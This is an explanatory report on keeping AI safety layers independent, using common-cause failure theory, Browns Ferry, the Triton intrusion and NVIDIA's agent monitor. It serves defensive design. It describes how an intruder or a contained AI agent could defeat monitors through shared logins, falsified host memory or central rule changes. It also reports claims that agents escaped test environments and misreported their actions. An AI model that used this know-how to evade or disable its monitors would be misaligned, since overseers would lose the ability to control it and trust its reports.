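# Infrastructure independence between safety layers: separate cloud accounts, deployment pipelines and administrators

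## What it means for safety layers to be independent

Infrastructure independence between safety layers means that the safeguards around a system do not all run on the same computers, receive updates through the same channel or have the same administrators. A safety layer is one of several safeguards meant to prevent, detect or limit the same harm. For an AI system, the usual layers are a filter on what it writes, a monitor on what it does, a limit on which other computers it can reach, a log of its actions and a way to shut it off.

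Engineers call stacking such safeguards defence in depth. The idea began in the military, and nuclear engineers have developed it in great detail. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition: more than one protective measure for a given safety objective, so that the objective is met even if one of the measures fails. This definition covers the loss of one measure, but if a single event disables all of them, having more measures doesn't help.

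### Common causes

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 handbook *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* defines two events A and B as independent exactly when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For safety layers, this means that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more layers from one cause. Many writers also call this a "common-mode failure", though Wood and colleagues reserve that term for items that also fail in the same manner.

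Software is prone to common-cause failures because it doesn't wear out. Two pumps rarely lose their bearings in the same hour, but a program fails when some circumstance activates a mistake that was in it from the start, and every copy contains the same mistake. Wood and colleagues therefore describe a common-cause failure as the combination of the same hidden fault in several systems and a trigger that reaches them at about the same time. Their triggers include maintenance errors, disturbances that spread from a neighbouring system, and calendar dates, which can stop two copies of a program with the same calendar bug on the same morning.

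A shared dependency is anything that two layers both need in order to work. The nuclear handbook sorts the links between components into functional ones (a common power supply or input), spatial ones (the same room) and human ones (the same designers, procedures or maintenance crew). The human links deserve more attention than they usually get. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database maintained by nine countries with 202 reactors between them. When a common cause disabled every redundant component at once, the main reason was something people had done in design or operation, and manufacturing defects mattered less.

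### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Redundancy means having more than one of something. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. Separation means sharing nothing underneath. People often have redundancy or diversity and believe they have separation, so it helps to look at all three in a simple mechanical system.

The handbook of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes two cases about the pumps that feed emergency cooling water to a reactor. In the first, a plant has two electric pumps, and a design flaw in the motors can stop both, so redundancy doesn't protect against that flaw. Adding two pumps that run on steam turbines provides diversity, so the flaw can no longer cut off the water. In the second, all the pumps draw from one tank through one intake pipe, and a valve in that pipe can cut off the water regardless of how many pumps there are or how they differ.

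The same thing happens with AI reviewers. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who read the same faulty evidence and approve or reject an action by a two-out-of-three vote. Unsafe actions were approved 97.3% of the time when the reviewers matched and 96.8% when they had different model labels. Separate routes to the evidence lowered the rate to 6.72%. The programmers wrote the shared fault into the simulation, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how often real models fail together.

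Safety layers can also be separated by design. ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, has a routine control system that brings its equipment into the right state for taking data. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the detector's dedicated Detector Safety System, which can force the equipment into a safe state without going through routine control.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

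If two independent layers each miss a harmful action 1 time in 100, both miss it 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). A third such layer lowers the rate to 1 in a million. The quantitative case for defence in depth rests entirely on this multiplication, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

The simplest correction for shared failures is the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer K. N. Fleming developed in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, disable the whole group, while the rest affect only that component. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

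Let each layer fail with probability p = 0.01 and let beta be 0.05, so that one failure in twenty has a shared cause. Both layers then fail together with a probability of about

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059,

or 5.9 in 10,000. That is nearly six times the independent figure, and about 85% of it comes from the shared cause. Put differently, once one layer has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 5.9% instead of 1%. A third layer with the same shared cause changes only the small term: 0.0005 + (0.0095)³ is still about 5.0 in 10,000, some 500 times worse than the 1 in a million that full independence would give.

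| Beta | Two layers fail together, per 10,000 | Three layers fail together, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, the joint failure rate is almost exactly beta times p whenever beta is above zero. Adding layers beyond the third barely reduces that rate, but cutting beta from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces it by a factor of five.

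The beta of 0.05 is illustrative, and the model has limits. It treats the layers as alike, holds beta constant, and assumes that every common-cause event disables every layer in the group. That last assumption is clearly too pessimistic for nuclear hardware. Of the 2,197 common-cause events that Chatri and colleagues count, 173 disabled all the redundant components and another 267 disabled at least two but not all; the rest left most of the equipment impaired but working. The 1989 handbook likewise finds the model only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four components and too pessimistic beyond that. The assumption may be more accurate for software. Five of the database's ten events involving digital control equipment disabled all the redundant components, though ten events are too few to support a firm conclusion.

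The beta for a pair of layers also does not determine how a third will behave. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* calculates how often larger groups fail at once under several failure models with the same pairwise beta, and the rates differ. Nor does a beta from one industry carry over to another. The handbook's last appendix was going to compile published values, but it contains only a list of references because the values depend so heavily on how each analyst defined a failure. The handbook recommends using such numbers for rough screening at most.

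There is a further catch when one mechanism combines the verdicts of several layers. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply the beta-factor split to three AI models that vote on an answer. They add a term for the voting step itself:

system failure = V + (1 − V) × F,

where V is the probability that the voter fails and F the probability that at least two of the models do. No number of extra models can push the total below V. In their calculation for a system that extracts chemical hazard warnings, a voter that fails on 5% of requests uses up most of the benefit of having three models. In a stack of safety layers the counterpart is whatever acts on the alarms. Three good monitors that all rely on one shut-off switch are no better than the switch.

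Layers can also protect less than expected without sharing a cause of failure, because some of them may not face the threat at all. One has to check this before asking whether the layers are independent. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) multiply assumed miss rates for an insurance company's AI assistant. When a user types a prompt injection, text that tricks a language model into following an outsider's instructions, the model misses it 40% of the time, the input filter 30% and the output filter 50%, so 6% of these attacks get past all three. When the injection is inside a document that the assistant retrieves, it rarely reaches the input filter, and 42% get past the same three layers. A request for files that the user has no right to read gets past all three every time, and only an access check on the documents stops it.

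### Accidents and attackers

Accidents such as a full disk, an expired certificate or a mistyped command damage a shared part only by chance, and past records can help estimate how often this happens. An attacker looks for the shared part deliberately. One who wants to disable four safeguards and learns that a single administrator's login controls all of them has no reason to defeat them one by one.

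When an attacker targets the login that all the layers share, nearly every success is a common-cause event, so the effective beta is close to 1 even if accident data suggest a lower value. If the attempt to steal the login works 1 time in 100, all the layers fail together 1 time in 100, however strong each layer is. Strengthening the layers can even raise beta, because the shared login becomes the easiest way in by comparison. The attacker may be an outsider, an employee or the AI system that the layers are meant to contain.

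Security researchers disagree about how much probability can contribute here. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) discuss the common argument that redundancy without diversity is useless against a systematic attack, but they defend probabilistic reasoning for security and find that basic results from reliability engineering carry over. That seems right as long as the probabilities account for the attacker's knowledge and resources, which a constant taken from equipment failures does not do.

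Cryptographers often ask whether there is any single thing whose loss would defeat every layer. Some designs derive a secret key from two unrelated methods, so that a break in one does not expose the key. As *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) explains, the existing proofs cover every pattern of compromise that leaves at least one method intact, however strongly the two are correlated. They do not estimate how likely both methods are to fail. Beta-factor models estimate how often layers fail together but guarantee nothing. When the cause is deliberate, the cryptographers' question is the safer one to start from.

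Some defences work against only one kind of cause of failure. If a company installs an update on a few machines first and waits a day, it will catch a bug that crashes them immediately, but not malicious code written to stay inactive for a week.

### Accounts, pipelines and administrators

Most companies rent the computers their software runs on from providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. A cloud account groups the resources a customer rents, the permissions to use them, and the bill. (Google's nearest term is "project", Microsoft's "subscription".) Customers manage these resources through the control plane, the part of a computing system that configures and manages the rest, where a single command can create or delete a thousand machines. A safety layer inside an account stops working if somebody deletes the account, if the provider suspends it over an unpaid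 bill or suspected fraud, or if a program with rights across the whole account erases the wrong thing. How well two accounts are isolated from each other depends on how the customer sets them up.

A deployment pipeline, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), is the automated chain that builds, tests and releases software. It has standing permission to replace the programs on every machine it serves, so it can disable a safety layer whose own design is sound. A faulty release can crash the monitor, a changed setting can raise the alarm threshold so high that nothing reaches it, and an intruder in the pipeline can ship a version of the monitor that always reports normal conditions. Nuclear plants have long faced a similar risk, that maintenance staff will repeat the same mistake on several components. In one example from the handbook, mechanics service three pumps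 a month apart and test each one a month after its service, so they will probably discover a mistake on the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third. The handbook gives similar credit for using different people on different components. A pipeline that sends one release to every layer within the same minute leaves no time to discover a mistake in one layer before it reaches the others.

Privileged access is the power to change or switch off a system. Administrators hold it, and so do many programs, including pipelines. In most companies, an identity provider controls who can use it. This is the central service that checks who someone is and lets them into other systems. Programs prove their identity with passwords and keys, which they usually fetch from a secret store. Anyone with enough privileged access can disable a layer without breaking it. They can stop the program, edit its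 rules or delete its records, and the computer treats these as legitimate commands. Privileged access also tends to accumulate. Darapaneni and colleagues trace much of the excess power of AI assistants to broad permissions that developers grant to prototypes for convenience and never withdraw. The classic remedy is separation of duties, dividing a sensitive action among people so that none can complete it alone. Most organisations also need an emergency login for when the normal one fails, but it gives whoever holds it access to every system.

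### An invented deployment

The following example is invented. A retailer runs an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Four layers guard it:

- an output filter on the agent's own machine, which checks each message and refund before it leaves;
- an action monitor on another machine, which reads a running record of what the agent does and raises an alarm at suspicious patterns;
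- a network limit, which lets the agent contact only the order database, the mail server and the payments system;
- an audit log with a shut-off, which records every action and cuts the agent's connection when refunds pass a daily total or an operator gives the order.

The agent, the filter and the monitor all use the same language model. The company network copies the agent's actions to the monitor and the log, and it also carries out the shut-off. The identity provider and the secret store come from outside suppliers. Everything else is in one cloud account, which one team manages through one deployment pipeline.

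In the table, "yes" means losing or misusing the dependency can switch the layer off or leave it running without the information it needs. The last column gives the count after the retailer moves the monitor, log and shut-off to their own account, pipeline and administrators.

| Dependency | Output filter | Action monitor | Network limit | Log with shut-off | Layers it can disable | After the move |
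|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment pipeline | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Administrators | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Identity provider | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Network | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Secret store | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Underlying model | yes | yes | no | no | 2 | 2 |

Initially, four dependencies can each disable all four layers. Moving the monitor and the log to separate infrastructure stops three of them from doing so. Deleting the agent's account, shipping a bad release to it or stealing one of its administrators' logins now removes only the filter and the network limit. The monitor and the log keep running and can still cut the agent off.

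The new administrators are different people, but they still log in through the same identity provider, so anyone who controls that provider can log in as either team. To prevent this, the retailer has to give the second team logins that do not go through the shared provider, such as physical security keys registered directly with the second account.

A rough calculation shows how much that detail matters. Suppose each layer on its own misses 1 harmful action in 100, and each dependency independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken when the action occurs. In the original arrangement, all four layers fail together about 4 times in 10,000, almost always because of one of the four dependencies that reach every layer. Moving the monitor and the log requires a new account, a new pipeline and a new team, and reduces the rate to about 1 in 10,000, a fourfold improvement. Separate logins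 are probably the cheapest step, and they then reduce it to a little over 1 in a million, a further improvement of roughly seventyfold. Whatever the order of the steps, most of the improvement comes from removing the last dependency common to all the layers.

This calculation assigns a separate probability to each identified shared dependency, while a beta factor covers the causes that nobody has identified. The nuclear handbook uses the term "common cause failure" only for failures from those unidentified causes, which in the retailer's case would include any dependency missing from the table. Such dependencies are easy to miss. If the secret store had been inside the first account, deleting that account would also have removed the keys of the monitor and the log, even though the diagram showed them as separate.

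The retailer could also build a second network, use a different model for the monitor and rent a second secret store. A different model would help to the extent that the two models are not fooled by the same inputs, which only measurement can establish. But each addition brings more equipment to configure and more ways to get it wrong. Wood and colleagues warn that designers who avoid all common elements can end up with systems that are extremely complicated, inefficient and possibly unreliable. A simpler way to handle network faults is for the payments system to require a short-lived pass, which the shut-off renews every few minutes and only while records keep arriving. A fault that cuts off the monitor and the log then stops refunds too. The drawback is that refunds also stop whenever the network fails for fifteen minutes or so, and someone at the retailer has to resist turning the rule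 off.

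## Physically separate safety systems: Browns Ferry, Triton and NVIDIA's agent monitor

In 1975 the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had duplicate safety equipment, but many of the cables for both copies ran through the same rooms, so one fire could disable equipment that stood far apart. At a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, the safety controllers were separate machines, but intruders could reprogram them from a computer on a shared network. In September 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released a monitor for AI agents that runs on its own hardware. Both older cases help in judging how much protection it can give.

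### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers were sealing air leaks around the cables that pass from the plant's cable spreading room into the Unit 1 reactor building. Lochbaum explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) that cables from all over the plant came together in the spreading room on their way to the control panels in the control room directly above, which Units 1 and 2 shared. A worker held a candle to a gap to see whether the flame moved in the draught. The foam in the seal caught fire, and the draught drew the flames through the wall into the reactor building.

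The first signs in the control room were smoke from beneath the panel for the emergency core cooling system and pumps that started again after an operator had switched them off, according to CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power. When insulation burns away, a live wire can touch a control wire and send equipment a false command, a fault engineers call a hot short. The operators watched these signs for about ten minutes before they began to consider shutting down. They stopped the Unit 1 reactor at 12:51 p.m., and at 12:55 its safety systems began to lose electrical power. Unit 2 followed a few minutes later.

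A reactor core keeps producing heat for days after the nuclear reaction stops, so it still needs cooling water. Shortly after 1 p.m., the valves on Unit 1's main steam lines closed, as they were designed to do whenever they lose power, to keep radioactive steam inside. According to an accident analysis by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), steam could then no longer reach the condenser, where it would have given up its heat, or the turbine that drove the feedwater pump, the last remaining source of high-pressure cooling water. The fire disabled every emergency core cooling system in Unit 1 and many of Unit 2's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

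The operators then cooled Unit 1 with equipment that was not part of the emergency system. They opened relief valves to vent steam until the reactor's pressure was low enough for a condensate booster pump, part of the normal power-generating equipment, to push water in. A small pump that serves the control rods added a little more. In the evening they lost control of the relief valves for nearly four hours, the pressure rose again, and only the small pump could still deliver water. The water's lowest level that day was about four feet above the fuel. Normal shutdown cooling did not return until 4:30 the next morning. Without adequate cooling in the meantime, the core would have suffered severe damage, according to the NRC's analysis.

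The fire took about seven and a half hours to put out. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that staff discharged carbon dioxide into the spreading room three times and put out the fire there by 4:20 p.m. The fire in the reactor building was harder to put out because the cables burned about 20 feet above the floor and the plant's managers did not want water near live electrical equipment. The fire brigade got permission to use water at about 7 p.m. and put the fire out 45 minutes later.

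The fire burned only about 1,200 square feet but damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related. The safety-related cables served both of the plant's redundant safety divisions. The pump that did most to save Unit 1 met a lower engineering standard than the pumps that failed, but it kept working because the fire did not reach its cables.

### The rule on separating cables

The regulation that followed, Appendix R to part 50 of the NRC's rules, took effect in February 1981. It deals in "trains". A train is a complete set of the equipment needed to shut a reactor down and keep it cool, and a fire must leave one train undamaged. Where both trains pass through the same part of the plant, the NRC accepts any of three arrangements:

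- a barrier between them that withstands fire for three hours;
- 20 feet of distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression;
- a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression.

The three-hour wall works even if every detector and sprinkler in the building fails. The other two arrangements only delay the fire and rely on other equipment to put it out, so a broken water main or a dead detector circuit can weaken them. A plant that can't manage any of the three can install another means of shutdown whose cables avoid the area.

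Appendix R allows one fire to destroy both copies of a system meant for another kind of accident, provided that safe shutdown doesn't depend on it, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The regulators concentrated the expense of separation on the function that had to survive. By the same reasoning, the invented retailer would separate its refund agent's shut-off first and leave the output filter where it is.

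The rule also covers cables not classed as safety equipment. Plants had to look for "associated non-safety circuits" that could stop a safety system or make it misbehave, for instance through a hot short. This meant surveying nearly every wire near the pumps as well as checking where the pumps stood. An organisation that wants to separate the layers around an AI system needs a similar survey of its logins and configuration services.

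### Existing plants struggled to comply

Most of the expense fell on existing plants. Every plant licensed before 1979 had to meet the separation requirement, even if the NRC had previously approved an alternative for it, and had to reassess each area where cables from both trains ran together. Moving a cable in a finished reactor building means drilling through thick concrete, sometimes in radioactive areas, while the reactor is shut down. A group of utilities led by Connecticut Light and Power sued to overturn the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1982.

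Progress was uneven. The NRC's *Supplemental Guidance on 10 CFR 50 Appendix R* (1984) describes one plant whose owner had never worked out which parts of the building counted as separate fire areas. Inspectors there found significant failures to separate redundant trains. Two years later the NRC complained that some owners had finished or nearly finished while others had "barely begun", after long negotiations and repeated requests for more time. The schedule was supposed to end in 1985, but some owners were asking to extend it to 1990 or later.

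The NRC also granted hundreds of exemptions for particular rooms and cables. Many were probably sensible, since an 18-foot-wide corridor with little to burn in it may be safe even though it falls short of the 20-foot rule. But each exemption rests on an argument about a room as it was at the time, and someone has to notice when a later change to the room undermines that argument.

Some of the separation was also weaker than it looked. Many owners enclosed cables in a fireproofing material called Thermo-Lag, but tests around 1990 showed that it failed well before its rated time. The programme was meant to remove a common cause of failure within each plant, but it left dozens of reactors relying on the same defective material.

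Other owners left cables unprotected and planned to send a worker to open a valve or start a pump by hand, often without asking the NRC's permission. In 2005 the NRC proposed to accept such manual actions under set conditions. NIRS, an American campaign group, called the proposal a "Trojan Horse" that would let owners use human action to make up for fire protection that broke the rules. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006.

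Manual action is a reasonable last resort, but it doesn't justify running the cables for two safety trains through one tray. It saved Unit 1 at Browns Ferry, though the operators were improvising with damaged controls. A plan that depends on someone walking through smoke to a particular valve also depends on breathing equipment, lighting, a passable corridor and enough people on shift.

Since 2004 owners have had another option, the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. It lets them estimate how often a fire would start in each area, how likely it is to damage both trains, and how much that adds to the risk of core damage. If the added risk is small enough, the cables can stay where they are. Dozens of reactors have switched to this approach, including those at Browns Ferry. Unlike the uniform distances in Appendix R, it directs money to the rooms with the highest risk.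 But it depends on the analyst finding all the circuits that matter and on fires behaving as the model predicts. The estimate is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, as is a beta factor taken from past accidents.

### Triton: a separate controller on a shared network

Chemical plants and refineries usually have two control systems. The basic one keeps the process running by adjusting temperatures, pressures and flows. The second, the safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if a reading reaches a dangerous level. The two normally use separate controllers, so a fault in the first should not disable the second.

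The Saudi plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so one failed processor doesn't affect the outcome. In June and August 2017, some of these controllers shut down part of the plant when there was no dangerous condition. Staff attributed the first shutdown to an equipment fault. After the second, investigators found malicious software on the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write and load the controllers' programs. The security company FireEye published the first detailed account that December and named the software Triton. In 2022 the U.S. Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the intrusion.

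The safety controllers were physically separate and triply redundant, but the plant's networks connected them to almost everything else. The intruders moved from the company's office network to the plant's control network, where they could reach the engineering workstation, whose commands the controllers accepted. Each controller also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it.

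Triplication did not prevent this, since one workstation supplied the program for all three processors, but it did help reveal the intrusion. FireEye's investigators concluded that a check comparing the processors had failed and that the controllers had then shut the process down, as they should after an internal fault. The intruders probably did not intend the shutdown. If their changes had passed the check, the plant could have kept running with safety controllers that no longer protected it, and staff would have had no obvious reason to investigate.

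IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, already addressed most of this. A plant that does not build its basic control system to the standard's requirements must keep that system separate and independent enough that the safety system still works. Designers must also check that common-cause failures between protective layers, and between those layers and the basic control system, are rare enough to support the claimed risk reduction. A failure of the programming interface must not prevent the safety system from acting, which may require disconnecting the interface during normal operation. The 2016 edition added a requirement for a security risk assessment of the safety system.

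None of this forbids a network connection, which lets operators see the state of the safety system on the same screens as everything else and lets engineers diagnose a faulty sensor without driving across the site. FireEye recommended separate networks for safety systems where technically feasible, programming workstations connected to no other network, and key switches left in programming mode only during scheduled work. The key switch costs almost nothing to install, but people tend to stop walking to the cabinet each time to turn it.

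### How NVIDIA's agent monitor works

A similar problem arises when an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs shares a computer with its monitor, because an agent that gains full control of the machine also controls the monitor. In its launch post of 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) cited reports from several leading AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done. NVIDIA's response is the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines a software layer, OpenShell, with a hardware-based one, Sentry.

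OpenShell is open-source and runs on the host, the computer where the agent works. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads* (Thadaka, 2026) lists four parts. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request against a policy and controls the agent's access to passwords and keys. A gateway, the system's control plane, creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. A "policy prover" checks mathematically that a policy grants nothing beyond a ceiling the organisation has set. This can catch an overgenerous policy before it takes effect, but it can't check whether the ceiling is sensible.

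Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit and which is in effect a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. In NVIDIA's design, the card sits on the host's only path to the language model, and an agent that loses contact with its model can't decide what to do next. NVIDIA (2026) describes two main programs on the card. DOCA Tower intercepts the agent's network traffic, decrypts it and checks each request against a set of rules. DOCA Argus reads the host's memory directly to identify which programs are running.

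Argus needs no software on the host. According to NVIDIA's post on the card's security software, Argus identifies the host's Linux version and uses a matching map to find the parts of memory that list running programs. It then compares the fingerprints of those programs with a list of what should be running, and looks for warning signs such as an unexpected command shell or an unfamiliar network connection.

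The table's last column assumes that an intruder, or the agent itself, has taken full control of the host's operating system. Its entries are inferences from the design, not test results.

| Part | Where it runs | Task | After a takeover of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell sandbox | Host | Confines the agent's files and programs | The intruder can remove it |
| OpenShell supervisor | Host | Checks requests and controls access to keys | The intruder may bypass it and take keys it has handled |
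| DOCA Tower | BlueField-4 | Inspects traffic and applies rules | Keeps running, but sees only what the host sends |
| DOCA Argus | BlueField-4 | Reads the host's memory | Keeps running, but may read falsified data |
| Activity records | BlueField-4 | Preserve evidence | Earlier entries survive; later ones may be misleading |

### What a compromised host can still do

NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies on the card, because the card is isolated from the system it protects. This is plausible for tampering from the host, since the host's administrator password doesn't give access to the card and a crash of the host's operating system doesn't stop it. The claim about bypassing is harder to support. The card can block a connection that breaks a rule, but an intruder who sends stolen data through a permitted service may look like an agent doing its job. Tower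 also cannot inspect activity that stays inside the host, such as one program reading another's files.

Argus can see inside the host, but the host supplies the memory that it reads. Researchers have studied this arrangement since at least 2004, when Nick Petroni and colleagues at the University of Maryland described Copilot, a plug-in card that checked a computer's memory without help from its operating system. It detected all twelve rootkits they tried (programs that hide an intruder's presence), each within 30 seconds. Three years later the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska demonstrated that software on some computers could make such a device read different memory contents from those the processor was using. Later research found that a card that checks at intervals can also miss changes an intruder reverses between checks. Newer hardware and continuous monitoring make both problems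 harder to exploit, but a separate observer that gets its evidence from the compromised machine is still only partly independent of it.

The programs on the card also depend on each other. DOCA Vault, another of these programs, decides which processes may open which stored files, using what Argus reports about the requesting process. If the host gives Argus false information, Vault may grant access that it should refuse. NVIDIA presents this sharing of information as an advantage, and it probably is for detecting ordinary intrusions, but it means that Argus and Vault shouldn't count as two independent layers.

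### Vendor claims and outside assessments

Most of the public evidence about the platform comes from NVIDIA. *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (Thubron, 2026) reports the company's claim that Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds. That figure covers only the response time once Sentry has recognised a violation. How often it recognises one matters more for safety. NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano also told reporters that the platform could have stopped that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, if the leading AI companies had used it in early model evaluations (Thubron, 2026). NVIDIA had a commercial interest in both the product and Hugging Face, which it bought for $13 billion (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia releases AI safety software*). Whether the platform could have stopped the breach depends on which policy the companies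 would have set and whether the agents' route would have crossed a monitored card. A demonstration that replayed the incident would be much better evidence than Boitano's statement.

Arm, whose processor architecture NVIDIA uses in both the host and the card, agrees that a separate processor keeps the controls independent of the system running the agent. Arm is a supplier, however, so it is not an outside assessor. Support from customers is mixed. Zahn (2026), in *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*, lists Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX among dozens of partners and notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google were not on the list at launch. A partnership announcement does not show that a company runs its own agents behind the card.

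Two earlier assessments cover OpenShell without Sentry. Trend Micro's *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix* calls the isolation of agents "a genuine architectural win" but objects that OpenShell doesn't inspect messages between agents, so one compromised agent can mislead a chain of others. Trend Micro sells security products, but the objection is sound. Tower partly addresses it by inspecting traffic that leaves the host, but messages between two agents on the same host may not cross the card unless the operator routes them through it.

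The analyst Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, credits OpenShell with moving control outside the agent's process and asks whether companies want such heavy infrastructure. The question applies even more to Sentry, which needs a BlueField-4 in every machine that runs agents. OpenShell also runs on other hardware, including Intel processors, so many companies will probably adopt the free software without the card. They will have a better sandbox, but its enforcement will still run on the host.

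### Who can change the monitor

In NVIDIA's design, the card sends its observations to central systems, which analyze them and can adjust protections and enforce new policies directly on the card. An operator can therefore respond to an attack on one machine by protecting all the others. But whoever controls the central systems can also loosen the rules on every card at once, much as the engineering workstation in Saudi Arabia could be used to rewrite the program of every safety controller.

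How well the host is separated from that route depends partly on configuration. NVIDIA's documentation for earlier BlueField cards describes an ordinary mode in which an administrator of the host can also install software on the card. In what NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode, the host loses that access, and the data centre's staff manage the card through the card's own connection. A buyer who overlooks this setting could pay for a second computer that the host's administrators can still control.

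Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder takes over the host 1 time in 1,000 and the central system that manages both host and card 1 time in 10,000. A monitor on the host is compromised in either case, about 11 times in 10,000, while a monitor on the card is compromised only in the second, 1 time in 10,000, if the host cannot deceive it. Moving the monitor to the card therefore removes about nine-tenths of the risk. No improvement to the card can remove the rest, because that requires a management system that the host's administrators, and anyone who steals their logins, cannot enter.

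A company that rents its computers may get some of this separation without planning it, because the cloud provider's staff manage the cards and the company's own staff manage the agents. An intruder who steals a login from the company then can't reach the monitor's software. But the company has to trust the provider, and it will probably still want to write the monitoring rules itself, which gives its own administrators a way to affect the monitor. Both sides also depend on NVIDIA, which supplies their processors, the OpenShell software and the monitor. A faulty NVIDIA update could affect the agent's sandbox and the monitor in the same week, even though the two are meant to be independent.

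A stricter arrangement, modeled on the key switch on the Triconex controllers, would require anyone changing a safety rule to be physically present. This is practical for a chemical plant with a few dozen controllers. An operator with thousands of cards can't send someone to each of them for every update, but it could keep a short list of rules, such as the one that cuts an agent off from its model, in a part of the card that remote administrators can't write to. Updating those rules would be slow and expensive. That is acceptable for rules that should almost never change, but it would also delay the repair if one of them turned out to be wrong.

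## Experiments on whether separately built safeguards fail together

Putting a monitor on its own hardware protects it from faults and intruders on the machine it watches, but not from a mistake made by the designers of both systems. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how often people, and more recently AI models, make the same mistakes when they work separately.

The early work was on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and a voter adopts the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals near Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The method helps more when the versions fail on different inputs.

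### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven graduate students and advanced undergraduates each wrote a version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other.

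The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment elsewhere had used the same task, so the researchers could remove the ambiguities that had caused trouble there.

Each student received fifteen worked examples. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with the output of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. The inputs represented unusual events, and the researchers estimated that a million of them corresponded to about twenty years of real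 use.

The hypothesis was that the programs fail independently. If program *i* fails on a fraction pᵢ of the inputs, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the students' failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, but the researchers counted 1,255. That result was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

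Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100. But on each of two inputs, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same Irvine program failed every time it did. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought these faults came from the students misunderstanding the mathematics rather than from the specification, and that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone.

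### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

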